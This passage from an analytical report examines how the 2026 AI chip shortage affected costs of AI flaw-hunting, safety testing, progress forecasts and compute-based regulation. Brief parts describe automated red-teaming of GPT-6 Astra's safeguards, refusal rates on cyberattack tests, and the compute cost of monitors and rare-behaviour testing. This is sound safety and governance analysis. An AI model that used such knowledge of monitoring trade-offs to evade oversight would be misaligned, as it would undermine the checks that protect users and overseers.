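Companies that search their own code can spend far more. The security company Palo Alto Networks told The Information that Mythos had found more than two dozen critical flaws in about three weeks, roughly five times the usual number. It said Mythos had used more than $1 million worth of tokens "very quickly". That is about $40,000 per critical flaw if that sum covered the whole search. Digital Today noted that the company did not have to pay because Anthropic subsidised early testers.

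One analyst at another security company used more than 10 billion tokens in a month, which cost $41,700, according to Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*. That is about $4 per million tokens, far below the list price of $25 for input, probably because Anthropic charged less for text it had already processed. Tenable still concluded that scanning code continuously with Mythos would be too expensive.

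| Use of the model | Cost | After a 48 per cent rise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, one attempt on the older test network | $1.19 | $1.76 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, median run on the newer network | $168 | $249 |
| Mythos Preview, a thousand searches of OpenBSD | just under $20,000 | just under $29,600 |
| Mythos Preview, one Tenable analyst for a month | $41,700 | $61,700 |
| Mythos Preview, Palo Alto Networks' own code | more than $1 million | more than $1.48 million |

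Mark Beare, an executive at the security company Malwarebytes, argues that such costs limit AI-powered attacks, because finding flaws means searching a great deal of code (*The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing*, Compare the Cloud). His argument is persuasive for amateurs looking for unknown flaws in major software. It is weaker for governments and large criminal groups, which can afford $20,000, and for attackers who use known flaws that companies have been slow to repair.

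The limit also weakens as prices fall. Mythos 5 was priced 60 per cent lower, and at that price the Tenable analyst's month would have cost about $16,700. Even a 48 per cent rise would have brought it to $24,700.

### Who can still pay

High prices can hurt defenders more than attackers. A company that relies on 50 open-source programs would pay $1 million to search them all as thoroughly as Anthropic searched OpenBSD, while an attacker could pick one and spend $20,000. *Mythos*, a blog post by Semgrep, which sells code-security tools, argues that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defenders have missed. It suggests that some open-source teams may stop publishing their code because they can't afford to scan it continuously. But defenders can share the cost, because one thorough search of OpenBSD helps everyone who uses it.

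Defenders have another advantage with private software. Tenable found that Mythos works much better when it can read a program's source code, which outside attackers usually don't have. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix flaws before they release new code. They think attackers could gain in the short run if AI developers release their models carelessly.

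Giving only some organisations access to an AI model can help defenders more than attackers, but it mainly helps large defenders. The first organisations to receive Mythos were mostly big suppliers of important software, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026). Government backing can matter as much as money, as the White House showed when it objected to wider access.

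Ordinary rationing doesn't depend on what people want to do with a model. The Information reported that Higgsfield, an AI video start-up that gained 11 million users in five months, gave faster and better service to paying customers and to regions that brought in more revenue. This may exclude a student or a small charity, but not a well-funded fraudster or a criminal who uses somebody else's account without paying.

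Businesses also limit their own use of expensive models. In July 2026, customers of the payments company Ramp spent 8 per cent of their Anthropic model budget on Fable 5 and 28 per cent on Opus 4.8, according to Ramp billing data cited by Willison. Fable 5 cost twice as much per token, so these customers probably used about a seventh as many tokens on it as on Opus 4.8. Willison thinks the price made Fable 5 less popular, although Anthropic told Axios that a more intelligent model can cost less per completed task. A company that checks its code with Opus because Fable 5 is too expensive gets weaker protection.

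Overloaded services can also put defenders at a disadvantage. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's API was available 98.95 per cent of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours in total. A security team using the model to investigate a break-in can't wait for the service to return, whereas an attacker usually can.

### Harms that grow with total use

A shortage is more likely to slow harms that depend on how many people use AI and how much work it does, such as mass fraud, dependence on chatbots and rapid job loss. These harms differ greatly in how much computing power they need.

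Fraud by text message needs little computing power. Suppose a model writes 20,000 tokens in each attempt to deceive someone. At DeepSeek V4-Flash's price of $0.28 per million output tokens, a million attempts would cost $5,600, not counting input. At the $30 per million that OpenAI charged for its much stronger model in April, they would cost $600,000. A shortage could therefore push fraudsters towards weaker models and make some of their messages less convincing, but it would hardly reduce the number of messages. Fraud that uses realistic video needs more computing power, so a shortage would limit it more.

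Dependence on chatbots grows with the number of users and the time they spend. A strict quota can interrupt someone who talks to a chatbot all day. But ordinary chat takes little computing power compared with agents or video. Companies short of chips have also tended to protect existing subscribers or move people to smaller models, which people can become attached to as well.

Job loss is the harm that a shortage could slow most, because replacing a worker means running AI agents for hours every day. Epoch AI estimated that the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025 could generate 500 million output tokens a second from inputs of 128,000 tokens. If each job took 1 million output tokens a day, as much as Meta's average employee used, those racks could support:

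500 million tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ÷ 1 million tokens per job ≈ 43 million jobs

Doing a whole job probably takes more tokens than helping someone with it. If it took ten times as many, the limit would be about 4.3 million jobs. Shortening the inputs to 25,000 tokens would make the limit 12 times higher, while using a larger model would lower it. If capacity kept growing 3.4 times a year, the limit would rise from 4.3 million jobs to about 50 million in two years.

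A delay of a year or two could still help workers retrain and give governments time to adjust taxes and benefits, but it would also delay useful work by the same agents. The shortage slowed growth in AI use without stopping it. The Decoder reported that traffic through OpenAI's API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026, even as the company looked for more computing power and shelved projects.

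### Safety work needs chips too

A shortage can also weaken protection against AI's harms, because testing and monitoring models takes computing power. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used other AI systems to search for ways round the model's safeguards. This seems to have helped, as OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests in a test of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

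Some safety testing is inexpensive to run. The institute's 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 in total, based on the median cost per run. Building the simulated network took five months, so skilled staff were probably harder to find than chips. But too small a computing budget can make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the network, and Thesis9 notes that the model might have succeeded with more time or tokens.

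Tests for rare behaviour need far more runs. If a model does something dangerous in a small fraction of cases, the number of independent runs needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once is roughly:

runs needed ≈ 3 ÷ chance per run

Testers need about 30,000 runs to detect behaviour that occurs once in 10,000. At $168 per run, that would cost $5 million. The AI Security Institute has published a tool that saves computing power by continuing tests only until the estimates are precise enough. Even with such tools, testers still need many runs to observe a rare event.

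Monitoring uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers. If a second model read everything the main model reads and writes, and needed a twentieth as much computing power per token, it would add about 5 per cent to the load. At busy hours, the company therefore has a reason to check only some conversations or use a weaker monitor. With Astra, OpenAI instead gave its monitors more context for high-risk users, so each check uses more computing power. Other safeguards save computing power. For example, when Fable 5 passes a dangerous request to Opus 4.8, the model that answers costs half as much.

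Long-term safety research is easier to postpone because customers don't notice the delay right away. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

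The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of OpenAI's 2023 computing power. If OpenAI's total had grown by a factor of 3.4 each year, the promised amount would have been about 6 per cent of it after one year and less than 2 per cent after two.

Little public evidence shows how developers have divided their computing power since then. Even the 60 per cent that reportedly goes to research covers both work that makes models more capable and work that makes them safer. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said in spring 2026 that the company had to make difficult choices about which projects to shelve, but did not name safety projects among them. A developer could show whether safety's share had fallen by publishing its total chip-hours each quarter and how many it used for safety research, testing and monitoring.

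The shortage affected researchers outside the big companies more directly if they needed direct access to chips. Some safety research involves changing a model or studying its internal workings, which usually means running an open-weight model on rented hardware. A $100,000 grant paid for about 43,000 hours on a B200 chip in early March 2026, but only about 11,000 in late November. Researchers who only needed to query a commercial model were better off, because token prices fell in the autumn.

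## What shortages do to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI progress are based on computing power, because models trained with more of it have usually been more capable. A shortage can make a forecast wrong by slowing training, leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, or delaying wide use of an existing model. In 2026, the delay to wide use was the easiest effect to see. Developers rationed access for much of the year, yet progress at OpenAI and Anthropic seems to have sped up.

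### Effective compute

Forecasters often count effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes how companies probably measure that gain. Suppose a company trains a model with 10 units of compute in 2025 and a better one with 30 units in 2026. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed 100 units to match the newer model:

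efficiency gain = 100 ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3

growth in effective compute = 3 × 3.3 ≈ 10

The company used three times as much physical compute, but its effective compute grew tenfold.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, models AI progress by estimating how much effective compute a developer needs to reach a milestone and when the developer will have that much. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group first set the threshold for this milestone using the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. But nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In August the group added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI already speeds up engineers.

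A chip shortage slows the growth of physical computing power. How much that matters depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates vary widely. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model design 3.7 times, which together give a factor of about 44 in six years, or 1.9 a year. Leading developers probably do better, since they also have unpublished methods and some methods only help in large models.

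### From a shortfall to a delay

A simple formula turns a shortage into a waiting time. Suppose a deployment needs k times the capacity now available for it, and capacity grows g-fold a year:

capacity after t years = present capacity × g^t

The deployment can start when g^t equals k, which gives:

wait in years = ln k ÷ ln g

If the deployment needs twice the available capacity, and capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, the wait is ln 2 ÷ ln 3.4 = 0.57 years, or about 6.8 months. If developers also cut the compute needed to serve the same model to a third each year, effective capacity grows 10.2-fold a year and the wait falls to about 3.6 months. The threefold gain is an assumption. Patel and Han's figure is for training, and a method that reduces the compute needed to train a model does not always reduce the compute needed to run it.

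| Capacity needed | Wait if capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | Wait if efficiency also improves threefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times what is available | 6.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 5 times | 16 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 23 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 45 months | 24 months |

The wait grows with the logarithm of the shortfall, so even a very large shortfall delays a deployment by at most a few years, as long as growth continues at this rate.

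The most serious omission is competing demand, because other uses also take new chips. If those uses grow so fast that a deployment's share of total computing power halves each year, the capacity available to it grows only 1.7-fold a year, and the wait for a doubling rises from 6.8 months to almost 16. If its share shrinks by a factor of 3.4 or more each year, the deployment never gets the capacity it needs without paying more or displacing another user. Demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year in the spring of 2026, so this could easily happen to a product that earns little money.

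Computing capacity also grows in steps, as chips are delivered. Plus subscribers waited six days for GPT-4.5, at a time when OpenAI was expecting a large delivery of chips. If OpenAI's capacity had grown steadily at 3.4 times a year, it would have risen only 2 per cent in those six days. A developer can avoid such a wait by taking chips from research, or lengthen it by using an efficiency gain to run a larger model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

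### Longer lead times

The formula assumes that capacity keeps growing at the same rate. In October 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because each step up in scale takes longer than the last. Investors don't know what a much larger stock of chips would earn, so they are likely to expand in stages and check the returns from each before paying for the next. The lead time, which is the time from planning a project to using the result, therefore limits how quickly one stage can follow another.

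| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

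Epoch AI's rough rule is that every tenfold increase in scale adds a year to the lead time. It estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock around 2030:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years

Longer lead times move the date to about 2035. Epoch AI thinks the effect could be perhaps half as strong. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and xAI built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days. A government determined to speed things up could also spend a great deal at once.

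A year later, the lead times look about right, or even too short, given TSMC's timetable for new factories and the queues for gas turbines. Google planned to invest $180–190 billion in 2026 alone, close to the scale at which Epoch AI expected chip factories to become the main constraint, and TSMC was indeed short of capacity.

Investors have been less cautious than the argument assumes, since spending on that scale suggests they are not waiting for returns from the previous stage. Growth in total computing power had not clearly slowed by May 2026 either, when Epoch AI put it at 3.4-fold a year. That figure can't be compared directly with the 2.2, which Epoch AI calculated from one company's spending, because a dollar buys more computation each year. JPMorgan forecasts that growth in chip shipments will slow from 61 per cent in 2026 to 43 per cent in 2027, though newer chips also do more work.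 The evidence so far supports Epoch AI's view of the bottlenecks, but it is too early to judge a delay that would mostly occur after 2030.

### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how well its models had learned from their first and largest stage of training, called pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted to give developers a shared measure of progress that could also inform safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is called log-perplexity, or simply loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester shows the model part of a text and looks up the probability it gave to the token that comes next:

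loss = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A lower loss means better predictions. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 per cent for the correct token.

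METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The standard scaling laws, which relate loss to training compute, would have suggested a slowdown.

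The steeper line is based on only a few of the 13 models OpenAI tested. The test used a small set of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of the models' training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models but would not explain a change of pace in 2026.

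Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and reward. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of AI capability do not show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output tokens. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore does not imply an equal acceleration in what AI can do.

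For Anthropic, METR looked at capability itself. It spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Scores on a combined set of tests had risen about 15 points a year before October 2025 and rose about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. With other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80 per cent of the additional speed came from AI helping with the research:

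1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

On that estimate, AI assistance alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as before.

Outsiders cannot check the most important steps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The redactions include the evidence on training compute.

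The report nevertheless changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than any other single source. The group had already revised them several times in 2026:

- In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found progress running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario. They expected slower growth in training compute to reduce it further, before counting any help from AI.
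- In spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave even odds that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. With such a system, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go back to the best human team without AI.
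- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected that system in 2027. They gave a 35–65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The November dates come from several methods. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gives the summer or autumn of 2027, and extending what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model gives a median of February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's estimate. But three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of that model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4 per cent, which is a reason to be careful with its new dates too.

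The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. They already reflect the chip shortage, because they extend trends from a year when chips were scarce. Adding a further delay for the shortage would count it twice, unless the shortage gets worse in 2027, as TSMC expects.

### Other explanations

AI assistance is only one possible cause of the acceleration. The pseudonymous commenter gw offers a simpler explanation of OpenAI's curve in *gw's Shortform* (2026). In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described OpenAI's Spud model, finished around March 2026, as the result of two years of research. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could apply all that work at once and draw on computing power it had been unable to use. The commenter does not insist that this is right, but thinks METR should have considered it.

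In thezvi's reading, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. Raschka would like to see loss charted against training compute instead of dates. Without such a chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from more chips and how much from better methods.

Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, makes a similar objection about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models trained with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, perhaps simply because it got the same benefit later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared, long before coding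 agents could have contributed much.

If these objections are right, the 2027 forecasts are probably too early, because a delayed one-time gain does not keep accelerating. The objections would not show that the shortage had slowed research, since in both accounts the developers had enough chips to make rapid progress once they knew how.

### Faster research behind rationed products

Research can speed up while customers face quotas because each gets a separate share of a growing supply of compute. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for research and 40 for customers, which exactly meets demand. A year later it has 340 units. If it keeps the same division, research gets 204 units, 3.4 times as much as before, and customers get 136. But customer demand has grown tenfold, to 400 units, so the company can serve only about a third of it.

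A developer can speed up training further by giving it a larger share of its computing power. Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, even with total compute growing more slowly. This can't last long, because if total compute grows 2.2-fold a year, training's share has to multiply by almost 2.3 each year. A share of 20 per cent would have to reach 45 per cent after one year and more than 100 per cent after two.

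Better methods also need fewer new chips than larger models do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports that the capability of open-weight reasoning models at a given loss rose about half as fast as the overall frontier. A developer that could no longer do larger pretraining runs might still make considerable progress, though reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute too.

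Whether research could keep accelerating with almost no new chips depends on a ratio that economists of AI call r:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1 once AI does the research, each improvement produces enough new research to yield a larger one, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of hardware. If r is below 1, progress slows as good ideas become harder to find. Davidson warns that companies may overestimate r because some methods work much better in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, the 2026 methods are 3.3 times as efficient as the old ones at the new scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale. He thinks the error is probably small. Epoch AI is less confident about progress without more compute, because a company that can run fewer or smaller experiments will find fewer new methods.

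The November forecasts are about what a system can do inside the company that builds it. Wide use could come much later. If an AI that could do all white-collar work arrived at the end of 2027 and employers wanted ten times the available capacity, then by the formula, supply would take another one to two years to reach that level. Companies would begin replacing some workers well before then.

### Hardware overhang

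A shortage might also make later progress more abrupt. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that would let AI use jump quickly once some other limit is lifted. The argument has four premises:

1. Something other than chips limits the use of AI, such as electricity, a pause or a missing method.
2. Factories keep making chips in the meantime, and the chips remain useful.
3. The limit disappears suddenly.
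4. Developers can put the waiting chips to work quickly.

If all four hold, people have less time to adapt than if the same chips had come into use one by one.

A pure chip shortage makes the first premise false, because buyers install each chip as soon as they can get it. No stock builds up, and AI use can't grow faster than factories and software allow. A shortage of electricity can have the opposite effect, since the chips in use are limited by whichever is scarcer:

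chips in use = the smaller of (chips delivered, chips that can get power)

Microsoft had chips waiting for powered buildings in late 2025. Morgan Stanley forecast that American developers would lack about a third of the electricity needed for the chips sold through 2028. As a rough estimate, if that shortage left a third of the chips idle and they all got power on the same day, the computing capacity in use would rise by half. That equals about four months of growth at 3.4 times a year. The increase would matter, but it would be far from a sudden transformation.

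In practice the jump would be smaller, because grid connections come one site at a time and owners can send idle chips to data centres abroad. Chips also lose value in storage. TSMC checks on its customers' data centres before it expands, so a long power shortage should eventually reduce chip production.

The closest thing to a test came in May 2026, when Anthropic leased Colossus 1, much of which had apparently been idle. Unmet demand used up the added capacity almost immediately, and Anthropic was still rationing Fable 5 in June.

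A chip shortage does not rule out a compute overhang, because chips already in use can form one. A company that discovers a better training method can apply it to every chip it owns, including those it reassigns from customers and older experiments. Tripling the efficiency of the whole stock would add as much effective compute as 11 months of growth at 3.4 times a year. The commenter gw uses "compute overhang" in roughly this sense for OpenAI in 2026. If that account is correct, OpenAI went from Spud to GPT-6.2 Astra in five or six months during one of the industry's worst chip shortages up to that time.

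## What shortages imply for rules based on computing power

Governments already use computing power to decide which AI models to regulate, and some researchers think they could also use it to slow or steer AI. The shortage of 2026 offers some evidence on how well that would work. It slowed heavy use of AI, but mostly for ordinary customers, and a criminal who needed a model for a single attack would hardly have been affected. A government could target a limit more precisely, though many of the tools for checking compliance don't exist yet.

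### Why regulators look at chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and trained models that AI also depends on. They give four reasons:

- Regulators can detect it, because large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power.
- The holder of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm.
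- Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Very few companies make advanced chips, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

Rules based on computing power could exempt ordinary computers, since AI chips for data centres made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022. Governments could use computing power to see who is building powerful AI, to steer resources towards useful projects, and to enforce rules by cutting off violators' access to it.

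The case for rules based on computing power is strongest for training. Running one copy of a finished model takes fairly little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every computer that runs one. Sastry and colleagues therefore want rules on development as well as on deployment. The 2026 shortage mostly restricted deployment, so it is a better test of their case for regulating deployment than of their case for regulating training.

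### Thresholds on training

The EU and California both use training compute to decide which models need the closest attention. Under *Article 51*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks.

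California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers whose models exceed it must publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is twice the EU's threshold and a fifth of California's.

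The amount of computation is easy to estimate. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual approximations:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. A developer training such a model would pass the EU threshold after about 16 trillion tokens and California's after about 160 trillion. Use of the finished model does not add to the count. If Meta's employees put their 60 trillion tokens a month through it, they would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations a month, which is more than the EU's threshold for training. This estimate ignores savings from stored input and extra work on long inputs.

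A training threshold therefore doesn't measure how widely people use a model. An unreleased model can exceed the threshold while a model with a billion users falls below it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the European Commission also designate a model after considering its number of users. The EU presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

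In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose that large providers report monthly user numbers. They mainly worry that a widely used model with a political or cultural bias could gradually shift public opinion, even if it is far from the most capable. They leave out job losses because these come from AI in general, while the EU's law regulates particular models. A shortage could slow job losses more than other harms, but neither a threshold for training compute nor a count of one model's users measures them.

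Regulators also depend on what developers tell them. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check reported training compute. A developer can also stay below a compute threshold by distilling a stronger model.

### When capability comes from use

Developers can make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with more training:

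effective powers of ten = powers of ten of training + 0.7 × powers of ten of extra inference

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU threshold, and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference. The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 operations. That is above both thresholds, but the model would legally remain below them because its training used only 10^24 operations.

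This works only while the model can use the extra computation, and many methods stop helping at some point. Ord notes that developers were quickly raising that limit. Regulators could count inference toward the threshold, but they would then be regulating particular uses of a model, which is much harder than regulating the model itself. Ord's alternative is a lower threshold for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This rule would be less simple, and simplicity is one of the main attractions of a threshold.

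Heavy inference also means that a shortage delays mass use more than it delays a few valuable tasks. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the chips that trained a model can run only 1 per cent as many copies of it when training ends, but a customer with one very valuable task can still buy all the computation that task needs. This is awkward for safety, because the shortage slows a company that wants to automate 10,000 jobs much more than a government that wants to break into one network.

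Ord's argument rests partly on a scenario in which pretraining stalled at about GPT-4's level. OpenAI's loss record suggests that pretraining improved quickly again in 2026, so training thresholds have probably remained more useful than he feared. His point about location has held up better. He expected inference to spread over many sites, which makes it harder for governments to track AI by watching the largest data centres. For example, Anthropic leased Colossus 1, which was poorly suited to training but good enough for serving Claude.

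### What exists and what is only proposed

In April 2026, Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, rated 20 ways of governing AI through hardware. In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing the use of finished models. The table gives examples from both papers.

| Readiness | Hardware | Use of finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspections, export controls | Token counts, account checks, output filters, rate limits |
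| Near term | Identity checks for cloud customers, chip registries, location tracking | Running a model in a protected part of the chip that can confirm which software it runs |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Energy use per request as a regulatory measure |

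Location tracking shows how one of the near-term tools could work. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

A chip that responds to a server's signal within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The network could expose smuggled chips, but it wouldn't reveal who was renting a chip from abroad.

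The tools an international treaty would need most are the least ready. Leading chip companies would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop counters that reliably record a chip's operations, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Sastry and colleagues call remote enforcement through chips highly speculative and warn that hackers or governments could abuse an off-switch.

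Controls on use look more advanced because 15 of the 20 are already available as commercial products. But this rating means only that the technology is on sale, not that it would stop someone determined to evade it. In the September paper, Ansari finds no control that works adequately against a powerful state running its own model. People who fine-tune an open-weight model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

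Rate limits are the closest thing to the quotas companies imposed during the shortage. A regulator could lower them without building anything new. Anthropic's lowest paid tier allowed 30,000 input tokens a minute in May 2026, and its highest published tier up to 10 million. The AI Security Institute's attempts on its older test network used 100 million tokens. If nearly all of them were input, a customer on the lowest tier could process them in:

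100 million ÷ 30,000 per minute ≈ 3,300 minutes, or a little over two days

A rate limit low enough to prevent such an attempt would make the service useless for many ordinary businesses. An attacker could also divide the work among several accounts, so a rate limit is of little use without good identity checks.

### Two readings of the shortage

Supporters of compute governance can argue that the shortage showed limiting compute can constrain AI companies. Microsoft restricted new Azure subscriptions, Google couldn't supply all the capacity Meta wanted, Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 out of its cheaper plans. None of these companies could quickly replace the missing capacity with cleverer software, and a limit on compute would achieve little if they could.

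The same cases don't show that a government could have created the limits or aimed them well. The companies decided whose access to limit, mostly choosing new customers, free users and people on cheap plans. There is also less evidence that the shortage slowed training. DeepSeek postponed V4's training for media generation, partly because it lacked computing power, but OpenAI and Anthropic progressed faster than before.

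Companies responded to shortages by finding other sites, rationing access and becoming more efficient. Critics can cite these responses as evidence against compute governance, but not all of them count against it. Rationing is how a limit on total computing power takes effect. Companies' ability to move to other sites is a strong objection to a limit in one city or country, but a weaker one to a limit on worldwide chip production, since every site depends on the same factories.

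Efficiency is the most serious problem for these rules. It did not end the shortage, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues suggest this is because people find more uses for inference when it becomes cheaper, just as more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal in the 19th century. But a regulator worried about a particular ability cares about its cost, which keeps falling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the institute's newer network cost less than half as much as its predecessor's.

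Sastry and colleagues point out that any given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach each year, while the most capable models of the day still take enormous amounts of compute. Limiting compute can therefore delay a dangerous ability and give defenders time to prepare, but it can't keep the ability rare permanently. They also concede that compute rules can't reliably reach someone who runs a few copies of a small model. On this evidence, compute rules are useful against harms that grow with total use, but work poorly against attacks that need little compute and use a model anyone can download.

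### What a deliberate limit could do

Whoever sets a deliberate limit can choose its target, as Anthropic did when it reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for vetted partners. The EU can now make similar choices by law. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The power to choose also carries risks. For example, the White House objected to more Mythos users partly to protect the government's own access.

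A deliberate limit can also stay in place when supply grows. Sastry and colleagues discuss two versions, without recommending either. Under a quota, regulators would cap how many AI chips factories may make each year. Under a reserve, one or more governments would buy most of the leading chips at market prices and decide when to release them. In one example, the reserve releases half of the chips buyers ordered over six months and holds the rest for at least another six months.

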